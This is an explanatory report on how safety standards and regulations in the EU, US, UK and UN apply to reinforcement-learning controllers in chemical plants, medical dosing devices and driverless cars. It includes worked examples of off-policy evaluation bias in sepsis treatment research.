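The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A robot could therefore learn a faster path around a table, but not a higher speed limit near people. The risk assessment must cover the foreseeable ways the machine's behaviour will change, which is difficult for a policy that learns from whatever conditions it encounters.

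The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", but an online learner clearly fits the description. The status of a frozen policy is arguable, because it evolved during training but no longer changes. If the term covers only learning in use, a manufacturer could avoid independent assessment by freezing a network that is just as hard to understand. Applying it to every trained model would mean that even a very simple one needs outside approval. A manufacturer with a frozen policy in a safety function should settle the question with an assessment body before completing the design.

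### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A learned industrial controller can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

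Chemical production isn't on the infrastructure list. A policy at a waterworks could therefore be classed as high-risk while a similar policy at a more dangerous chemical plant isn't, unless the chemical plant's policy is part of a regulated product.

A safety component under the Act differs from a safety function in IEC 61508. The definition adopted in 2024 includes components that perform a safety function and also those whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that runs the pumps at a waterworks might meet this definition if a mistake could burst a water main. But one of the Act's recitals describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it and aren't necessary for it to function. The waterworks needs the policy to function, which suggests that the policy isn't covered. Operators of such policies need legal advice, because the separation between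 control and protection in IEC 61511 doesn't settle whether the Act covers them.

For a high-risk system, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. This process resembles the safety lifecycle, but the Act has no equivalent of the SIL table, so the provider has to set and justify the thresholds itself.

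Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it in a safe state. The reactor's stop button should therefore hand control to the conventional controller or trigger the protection system, not just freeze the cooling valve. Oversight also takes time. An operator may have twenty minutes to respond to a problem in the reactor, but has no realistic chance of correcting a robot arm that is about to hit someone.

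Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to do this. Communication robustness would help meet the article, but it covers only some of the possible faults. For systems that keep learning, providers must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. For example, if a cooling policy never sets a valve half-open, its future data will contain little evidence about what that setting does.

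The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Machinery Regulation applies earlier, so the postponement doesn't delay all requirements for industrial AI.

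### What industrial deployments have shown

Companies and laboratories have used RL to control real equipment. Most published results concern energy use or control performance, and conventional systems remain responsible for protection.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments that researchers from DeepMind and Google ran at two commercial facilities with Trane, a supplier of building control systems. The controller learned from recorded data and chose settings for the cooling equipment while trying to respect operating limits. It reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

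The paper is open about the practical difficulties, including learning from limited data and comparing results fairly when the weather changes. The developers ran and evaluated the experiments themselves, so the savings aren't independent findings. The operating limits give some evidence about whether a policy can save energy while keeping a building usable, but not about how often it would cause a dangerous event. Overheating a room is also much less serious than overheating a reactor.

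In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an RL policy control part of a chemical plant's distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days in a row. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked well. The policy had to keep the product within specification while making good use of waste heat.

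ENEOS Materials, which took over the business, later adopted the system for regular use. In 2023, the companies announced that it had cut steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. This is a company claim, and the comparison doesn't show how much a better conventional controller might have saved. The owner's decision to keep the system after the trial is stronger evidence that RL can be useful in a plant.

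Neither the trial nor the savings establish a safety level. The trial lasted 35 days, or 840 hours, while even SIL 1 requires a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours. A quiet month might also be due to a good protection system or favourable conditions. To judge the policy's effect on safety, one would need to know how often it brought the column close to a trip, how often operators took over, and whether these events were more or less common than under manual control.

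In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave and colleagues (2022) controlled a much faster process: hot plasma in a tokamak, a fusion device that holds it with magnetic fields. They trained a policy in a simulator and then used it on a tokamak in Switzerland, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

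A conventional controller started each plasma before handing over to the policy, and the researchers designed the training to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator represented poorly. The work appeared in a scientific journal with co-authors from the tokamak's own laboratory, so outside experts can examine it more closely than a company announcement. It is strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control a difficult physical process. But each experiment lasted only seconds, in a research facility with its own protection, and was meant to control the plasma rather than to measure the risk of damage or injury.

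Newer work has not demonstrated a safety function either. The 2026 plasma rotation experiment tested how well a policy followed its targets on a real fusion device. The hotel cooling policy, also from 2026, has only written commands to a log and has not yet controlled the valves.

These projects could add useful safety evidence at little extra cost, because plants already record alarms, trips and operator interventions. Suppose a column tripped six times in the year before an RL controller was installed and twice in the year after. That would be encouraging, but the company would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new pump or lower production. It would also have to check that the trip temperature was the same in both years, because raising it would reduce trips while making the plant more dangerous.

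## What must a learned controller satisfy in healthcare?

A chemical plant can often run a policy under a protection system that stops the process. In a hospital, stopping treatment may be as dangerous as continuing it, and nobody can take back a drug already in the patient's blood. Medical standards therefore cover the patient's response and the staff's attention as well as the device. Regulators may also want evidence that patients do well under the policy. For RL, most of this evidence comes from old hospital records, which provide little information about an untried policy.

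### Advice and automatic treatment

A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body and adjusts the treatment itself, while an advisory system leaves the decision to a clinician. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives examples of closed-loop devices, including insulin pumps that respond to glucose, ventilators that respond to blood oxygen, and infusion pumps that respond to blood pressure.

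The law treats advisory and closed-loop systems differently, but some advisory software is still regulated. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, which is difficult if a neural network outputs only a dose. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. In the EU, closed-loop treatment systems are in class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. Advisory software is also in class III if a decision based on its output could cause death or irreversible harm.

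A safety analysis also can't count a doctor's approval as a fully independent check on a learned controller, because the controller's suggestions can influence the doctor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the AI Clinician, an RL system that suggests doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed drugs for cases drawn from 24 patient scenarios. Seeing the system's suggestion changed their doses significantly, and adding a simple explanation didn't increase its influence.

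### Three standards for one device

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, reduces the risks and judges whether the total remaining risk is acceptable. It continues to collect information after the device goes on sale. The standard sets no failure rates like those in the SIL table, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify its own criteria. If the manufacturer can't practicably reduce a risk further, it may argue that the medical benefit outweighs that risk.

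IEC 62304 covers the software and sorts it into class A if a failure can't lead to injury, class B if one could cause minor injury, and class C if one could cause serious injury or death. To choose the class, developers assume the software will fail and ask what would happen next. An insulin policy with no other protection is in class C, although a separate device that reliably limits the dose could lower the class. Class C requires the most detailed design and testing records. As under IEC 61508, retraining the policy counts as a change that needs new analysis and tests.

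IEC 60601-1-10 covers closed-loop control of physiological variables. It counts the patient's response to treatment as part of the control system, so developers have to find out how much that response varies and what might disturb it. The device also needs a fallback mode, which it enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control.

A false sensor reading is harder to handle than a lost connection. An insulin pump that receives no glucose readings can return to a preset rate and sound an alarm, but a false reading may cause harm before the fallback starts. Suppose the policy aims for 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL. The true level is 120, but a faulty sensor reads 200, so the policy gives three units. Even if the device detects the fault ten minutes later and stops the pump, those three units will push the patient's glucose towards 30, low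 enough to cause unconsciousness.

The designers therefore have to check that the fallback works from the worst state the policy could have created. They could also limit the policy to one unit of insulin until the sensor has passed another check. After the same false reading, the patient's glucose would then fall only to about 90, which is harmless. This cap protects the patient even before anyone knows the sensor is wrong, but it slows treatment when a reading of 200 is correct.

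### What the FDA expects of a closed-loop device

The FDA recommends ISO 14971 and IEC 60601-1-10 and sorts the causes of hazards into three groups. The device-related group includes noisy sensors, cyberattacks, pumps that deliver a different amount from the one commanded, and communication failures and delays. Training on an unreliable network is relevant to these communication problems.

The patient-related group covers differences between patients and changes within one patient, such as those caused by illness, meals or other drugs. Manufacturers should consider both usual and worst-case clinical conditions. They should also identify how the device's method differs from current care. For example, a doctor may examine the whole patient before changing a dose, while the device uses a single measurement. For an RL policy, this comparison is a good way to find hidden variables that the designers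 left out.

The third group concerns the people using the device. Staff may trust it too much, watch the patient less closely or lose the skill to set doses by hand. These problems undermine the fallback mode, because a nurse who has not adjusted the drug for months may have to do so during an emergency.

The guidance isn't legally binding and explicitly excludes machine learning. The FDA advises developers of learned controllers to discuss their designs and test plans with the agency before applying for approval. A company with an RL policy therefore knows which hazards to address, but has to negotiate what evidence is enough.

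### Could an approved policy keep learning?

A manufacturer normally needs new approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get specified future changes approved along with the device. Congress authorised the FDA to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The plan has three parts, shown here for an imaginary insulin policy.

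| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned, and whether people or software will make them | Retrain the policy twice a year on new glucose records, with the same patient group and maximum dose. |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with criteria for acceptance | Release the update only if time below 70 mg/dL doesn't increase in any age group. |
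| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better control after meals might come with more low readings at night. |

This suits a policy that stays frozen between tested updates. The guidance also allows updates that software makes automatically and changes that differ between devices, so a plan could in principle cover a policy that adapts to its patient. But each change has to stay within the approved description and pass the planned tests, so a policy free to learn anything from any new experience would not qualify.

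Frequent updates are also hard to test. Suppose a patient has a dangerous low on one night in 100, and an update doubles that rate. The patient will still have no low on 98% of nights, so detecting the harm from one patient's readings would take too long. The manufacturer would need to test each update on many recorded or simulated patients, or restrict learning to a few settings with safe limits. For instance, it could let the policy learn when the patient usually eats, but not let it raise the maximum dose.

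Since 2 February 2026, the FDA has also based its manufacturing rules on ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for device companies. The agency considers the standard's requirements substantially similar to its old ones, so the change simplifies paperwork for international companies more than it changes what a policy must do.

The EU AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plan. Changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider defines them in advance and the first assessment covers them. The Act's duties for AI in regulated products now start in August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. The EU's medical device law applies whether or not that proposal is adopted.

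The UK's device regulator set up a national commission in September 2025 to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. Health software in the English NHS already needs a safety case under the standards DCB0129 and DCB0160. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) points out that such standards assume conventional software and fit learned systems poorly.

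### The AI Clinician and its claim

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The best doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented an RL policy for choosing these doses in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

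The controller learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to one American teaching hospital. Up to 72 hours of each record were divided into four-hour blocks, and each block was assigned to one of 750 patient states using 48 measurements and other details. The controller had 25 possible actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

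The team built 500 versions, chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit, and evaluated it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 points, compared with 84.5 for the policy. If discounting is ignored, these values correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. That would be an extraordinary improvement, given that the paper describes 10 to 15 years of failed attempts to reduce deaths from sepsis with new treatments.

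Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's suggestions. But no doctor had used the policy to choose doses, so the team had to use off-policy evaluation, which means using records of what doctors did to estimate what would have happened if they had followed the policy.

### How a few records come to decide the result

The AI Clinician's evaluation used a form of importance sampling. This method gives more weight to a record if the new policy would have been likely to make the same decisions as the doctors. Let μ(a | s) be the probability that a doctor chooses action a in state s, and π(a | s) the probability under the new policy. A record with T decisions has the weight

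w = π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T)/μ(a_T | s_T)

The basic estimate for N records, as given in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), is the average of each record's weight multiplied by its return R:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N)/N

Suppose there are 1,800 patients, and doctors choose a high or low dose for each of them three times. The new policy always chooses the high dose. For 800 of the patients, doctors choose it half the time, so all three decisions match the policy in about 800 × 0.5³ = 100 records. Each of these has a weight of 1/0.5³ = 8. For the other 1,000 patients, doctors choose the high dose 10% of the time, so about one record matches, and its weight is 1/0.1³ = 1,000. All other records have a weight of zero.

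If 80 of the 100 patients survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy depends almost entirely on the one remaining patient:

If that patient survived: (80 × 8 + 1,000)/1,800 = 91%

If that patient died: (80 × 8)/1,800 = 36%

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records would carry the same amount of information:

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights) = 1,800²/(100 × 8² + 1,000²) ≈ 3.2

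The estimate from 1,800 patients is therefore about as reliable as one from three. The AI Clinician uses weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that this reduces the variation but adds some bias. This method can't restore the missing information, and here it gives the same answers because the weights add up to 1,800, which is also N.

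The longer a treatment lasts, the less likely a patient's record is to match the learned policy at every decision. The AI Clinician's records contained about 14 decisions on average. If a policy names one dose each time and doctors choose that dose with a probability of one half, the probability that a 14-decision record matches throughout is one in 16,384. Only about one of the 17,083 training records would match.

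Effective samples in real studies have been similarly small. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) describes a sepsis policy whose evaluation on 3,855 patients had an effective sample of a few dozen. In a study of stroke drugs, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), Rhee calculated an effective sample of 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94 people.

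### How hidden illness can make a harmful policy look good

Larger samples don't solve every problem. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in their records, but doctors can see at the bedside that 500 of them are severely ill. With a high dose, 50% of the severely ill patients and 90% of the others survive. A low dose cuts both rates by 10 percentage points. The doctors give the high dose to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others, so 650 of the 1,000 survive.

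Now consider a policy that always recommends the low dose. If every patient received it, 60% would survive, which is worse than the doctors' 65%. The matching records contain 100 severely ill patients, of whom 40 survived, and 400 others, of whom 320 survived. Each record has the same weight, because the severity doesn't appear in the data. The estimated survival rate is

(40 + 320)/500 = 72%

The harmful policy appears to be seven points better than the doctors. An effective sample size of 500 and a narrow confidence interval would not reveal the error. To detect it, someone would have to know that severity influenced the doctors' decisions and is missing from the data.

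The reward can cause a similar error. Rhee rewarded policies for low disability three months after a stroke, but disability at that point depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start. Rhee evaluated the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which avoids the huge importance weights by training a separate model to predict returns. With one version of the reward, the policy appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, and the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

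This subtraction can also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's more cautious estimate. But the gain fell by 75%, so the removal of real benefit is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The study has one author, who works at a company, and uses one Korean registry. It is still a useful warning, because the first result would have passed a common statistical test.

### The dispute over the sepsis policy

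Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed in the original results that a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the evaluation favours policies that avoid treating very ill patients, because it gives little weight to cases in which the policy and the doctor disagree.

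They also criticised the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure may collapse, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within one block. The average then shows a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and a policy could learn to give it to others with normal pressure. Rewarding only survival makes this worse, because the policy gets no immediate signal that low blood pressure needs treatment.

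Jeter and colleagues built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient with dangerously low blood pressure, it recommended no treatment for several hours.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the re-creation couldn't show how the original would behave, because it used a different model and only a small fraction of the original data. The objection is fair, and one patient's record would be weak evidence in any case. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a research project and far from ready for use as a medical device.

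Their explanation of the no-drug result is less reassuring. They said the estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician can't owe its score to the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That rules out the simplest version of the problem. But the method had ranked an obviously bad policy above the doctors, and a policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still match the doctors' decisions mainly on patients who were likely to survive.

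The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the suggested action. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had chosen it. If the policy always chooses the suggested action, each matching clinician decision in those states multiplies a record's weight by at least 20.

Gottesman and colleagues, who include three members of the AI Clinician team, turned these problems into questions for readers of any such study:

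- Did the policy have all the information that influenced the doctors?
- How many patients really contribute to the estimate?
- Will the policy behave as intended in future, including at other hospitals?

They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. The further a policy departs from what doctors do, the fewer records there are to support it. Claims of large improvements from unusual treatments therefore deserve the most suspicion, even though researchers most hope to find such treatments.

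### Redesigning a sepsis policy around a hazard

Jia and colleagues began with a hazard instead of an estimate of survival. They took another deep RL model for sepsis and used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems, to study the whole path from the patient's data to the nurse who gives the drug. One hazard they identified was a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. The body clears the most common vasopressor within minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient quickly.

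The team defined a sudden change as a difference of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. They counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have had at least one.

| Source of the doses | Patients with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Redesigned policy | 170 (8%) |

The redesign added the latest dose change to the policy's inputs and changed the training objective to penalise jumps above the limit. In the proposed workflow, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the policy's suggestion, which helps to show how much the suggestion influences the final decision.

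The study found a dangerous pattern that a survival estimate would have hidden, and the redesign removed more than three quarters of the cases. The remaining rate of 8% is still almost three times the doctors' rate. The requirement was a rate "close to clinician practice", with no number, so the team could consider it met.

The limit also misses some large jumps. The policy's five vasopressor levels had typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a move between the lowest and highest levels exceeds 0.75. An increase from 0.04 to 0.786 is almost twentyfold, but it doesn't count because the difference is 0.746. A better requirement would also limit the relative change and set an agreed maximum rate. It would need an exception for emergencies, when a rapid increase may save the patient's life.

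The researchers checked the policy's suggestions against old records, so they did not measure whether patients would do better with the new version. They also developed the safety argument in detail for only this hazard. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes a related project that applied the university's safety method for machine learning to the AI Clinician itself.

### What happened when researchers turned to patients

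Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested an insulin-dosing policy on 16 hospital patients. The patients' average daily blood glucose, the main endpoint, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL) under the policy.

The trial had no control group, however, so hospital meals, closer attention or ordinary insulin treatment might also have lowered the patients' glucose. It was also far too small to rule out serious harm. A trial of 16 patients has about a 5% chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in six. This was a reasonable first test of feasibility, but it can't show that the policy is safer than a doctor.

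OVISS, a study of vasopressin published in *JAMA* in 2025, was much larger but didn't treat anyone. Doctors may add vasopressin as a second vasopressor when norepinephrine, the usual one, isn't enough. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to add it, using the records of 3,608 patients, and evaluated the policy on the records of 10,217 others. The policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

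The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions had agreed with the policy, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. As in the AI Clinician study, unrecorded differences may explain part of this result. *ABC'S of AI* advises caution because the benefit is larger than earlier research suggests. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with no benefit. Those trials didn't use the policy's rule, so better timing might still help.

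*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a newer randomised trial that addresses part of this question. Hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and starting it at 0.4, though doctors may depart from the assigned threshold when a patient needs something different. If the earlier start saves lives, the trial will support the OVISS policy's general tendency to start vasopressin earlier. It won't show that the policy chooses the right moment for each patient, because both groups follow a fixed threshold.

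Testing that would require a randomized trial in which doctors either receive the policy's advice or don't, with deaths and serious side effects as endpoints. The trial would also have to record how often doctors reject the advice. If they overrule the policy whenever it suggests something dangerous, good results would support using it as an adviser, but not connecting it directly to the pump.

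## What must a learned controller satisfy in road, air and rail transport?

A driving policy affects pedestrians who haven't consented to it as well as passengers, who have almost no time to correct it, whereas a hospital can test a dosing policy on consenting patients with a doctor at the bedside. Road rules mostly let the manufacturer choose the technology but require it to justify that choice. Aviation guidance doesn't yet cover RL. Railways rely on conventional protection systems to stop a train in time, whether a person or a machine is driving.

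### One late braking decision

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead. The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 14 metres to stop once braking begins. If the policy brakes after 0.4 seconds, the car stops 2.4 metres short of her. If it brakes after 0.9 seconds, the car hits her at 8 metres per second (29 km/h).

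Different standards deal with different reasons for that half-second.

| Why the car braked late | Main standard | What the developers should have done |
|---|---|---|
| A short circuit held up the braking command. | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault and switch to a second braking channel. |
| Low sun hid the pedestrian from a working camera. | ISO 21448 | Add radar, or make the car slow down in low sun. |
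| The reward penalised hard braking so heavily that the policy learned to wait. | ISO/PAS 8800 | Trace the delay to the reward, retrain the policy and repeat the tests. |
| The company added a westbound evening route after claiming that the car never drives into low sun. | UL 4600 | Check the claim against each new route. |

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in that situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Braking late for a pedestrian in a city gets the worst ratings for severity and exposure. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, the event is rated ASIL C. In a driverless car nobody can brake instead, so the rating rises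 to ASIL D. At that level, the target for random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours.

ISO 21448 covers harm caused by a system that is working as designed. Its users look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a weakness in the system. They must also show, through both testing and analysis, that unidentified hazardous situations are rare enough.

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. The developer writes a safety case, has an independent assessor examine it, and keeps checking its claims against measurements from the road. The standard sets no required test distance or maximum crash rate, so two companies can follow it and accept different levels of risk.

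### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned policies

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification for AI in safety-related vehicle functions. It adapts ISO 26262 to address AI malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address weaknesses in the AI's capabilities. It also covers some controllers that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance and doesn't need to interpret the surrounding traffic. An RL policy that manages a hybrid car's engine and battery would be similar.

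The specification doesn't set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk, because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Developers instead have to argue that the risk is acceptably low for their own project. They take the hazards from the vehicle-level analysis, since hazard analysis is outside the specification's scope, and then derive requirements for the AI.

This step is harder for RL. ISO accepts any AI method, but its detailed guidance on deriving requirements is written for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. A braking policy may have several good actions at a given moment, and its safety depends on the whole sequence of actions, as with insulin doses. Its developers therefore have to set requirements for whole encounters, such as the smallest permitted distance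 from a pedestrian, and adapt the rest of the guidance themselves.

ISO is turning the specification into a series of full standards. On 7 October 2026, it registered projects for the first two parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for every kind of AI. Later parts can refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. Neither of the first two parts mentions RL in its scope, so manufacturers can't expect detailed requirements for it soon.

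### The UN rules for automated driving

Following a standard doesn't by itself permit a company to put a car on the road. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the rules don't cover driver-assistance systems.

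The forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, in which participating countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members, including the United States, put the rules into their own law.

New global rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of an automated driving system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. After release, they must monitor and report the driving system's performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

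Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects UN vehicle documents. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, calls the framework "strictly technology-neutral". A manufacturer can therefore propose an RL policy, but has no ready-made test for it to pass.

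Approval based on a safety case gives manufacturers freedom but puts a heavy burden on the approval authority, which needs experts who can find the case's weak points. A safety case can cover many more situations than a fixed braking test. The test is easy to judge, but a manufacturer could train a policy to do well on exactly the few situations it covers.

The rules also require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible. That is harder if a company trains and tests its policy in the same simulator, because an error in the simulated road grip affects both training and testing. Track tests, or a second simulator built by another team, would help expose such an error.

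As of October 2026, Regulation 185 is still a draft. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. Otherwise it enters into force at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected, which was about a month after adoption.

The forum's working group also wants to amend the rules in at least two rounds, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to a request listed by GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA describes the regulations as the start of a framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

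### Learning after approval

Type approval assumes that every car of a type behaves like the one the authority assessed. If each car's policy learned from its own journeys, a car in snowy mountains and one in a warm city would soon drive differently, and the original approval would no longer describe either of them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party was discussing this problem before May 2021, when an expert listed continuous learning in individual vehicles as an open issue.

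Draft UN guidance from 2023, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that AI software updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. A manufacturer could comply by freezing the policy between updates and releasing the same tested version to every car. Letting each car learn separately would be much harder to justify, unless the manufacturer restricted the learning to something like the passenger's preferred temperature. The UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

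### European, British and American approval

The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for existing road vehicles, but manufacturers can propose another. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would cover 4.38 million hours a year. At the indicative rate, it would cause about one death every two years and three months.

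The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for cars, aircraft and trains to the laws for those products. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must set safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

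The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. That company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it must provide. This could matter if an internal test of an RL policy reveals dangerous behaviour that the safety case doesn't mention. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi services from spring 2026 and planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

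The United States federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect. States decide whether and how companies may operate driverless cars on their roads.

Those federal standards mostly concern the vehicle, and many assume it has a driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a study of how 81 of them apply to new designs, including automated vehicles. Revising the standards to fit such designs would make it easier to certify a car without a steering wheel, but it wouldn't establish that the car's learned policy brakes in time.

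In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA requested public comments on the UN draft, including on conflicts with American standards. The agency explains that each country under the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its national process once the regulation is adopted, but may notify the forum that it can't incorporate it. The UN vote therefore doesn't yet oblige American manufacturers to submit a safety case.

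Incident reports provide some federal oversight in the meantime. In 2026, NHTSA applied to renew its reporting requirements for three years, with changes that reduce companies' work and focus on safety-critical information. These reports can reveal a dangerous policy only after incidents have occurred, whereas the European and British systems also examine the vehicle beforehand.

### What RL has shown on the road

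In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy by self-play in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Copies of the policy controlled all the vehicles and learned from their encounters with one another. The policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres without seeing any recordings of human drivers, and one eight-processor computer could simulate 42 years of driving per hour. The policy then beat earlier systems on three independent driving benchmarks.

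In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or about 153,000 hours. That is 6.5 incidents per million hours, which would fall within SIL 1 if every incident were a dangerous failure. It would meet the EU's suggested limit of one death in 10 million hours only if fewer than one incident in 65 killed someone.

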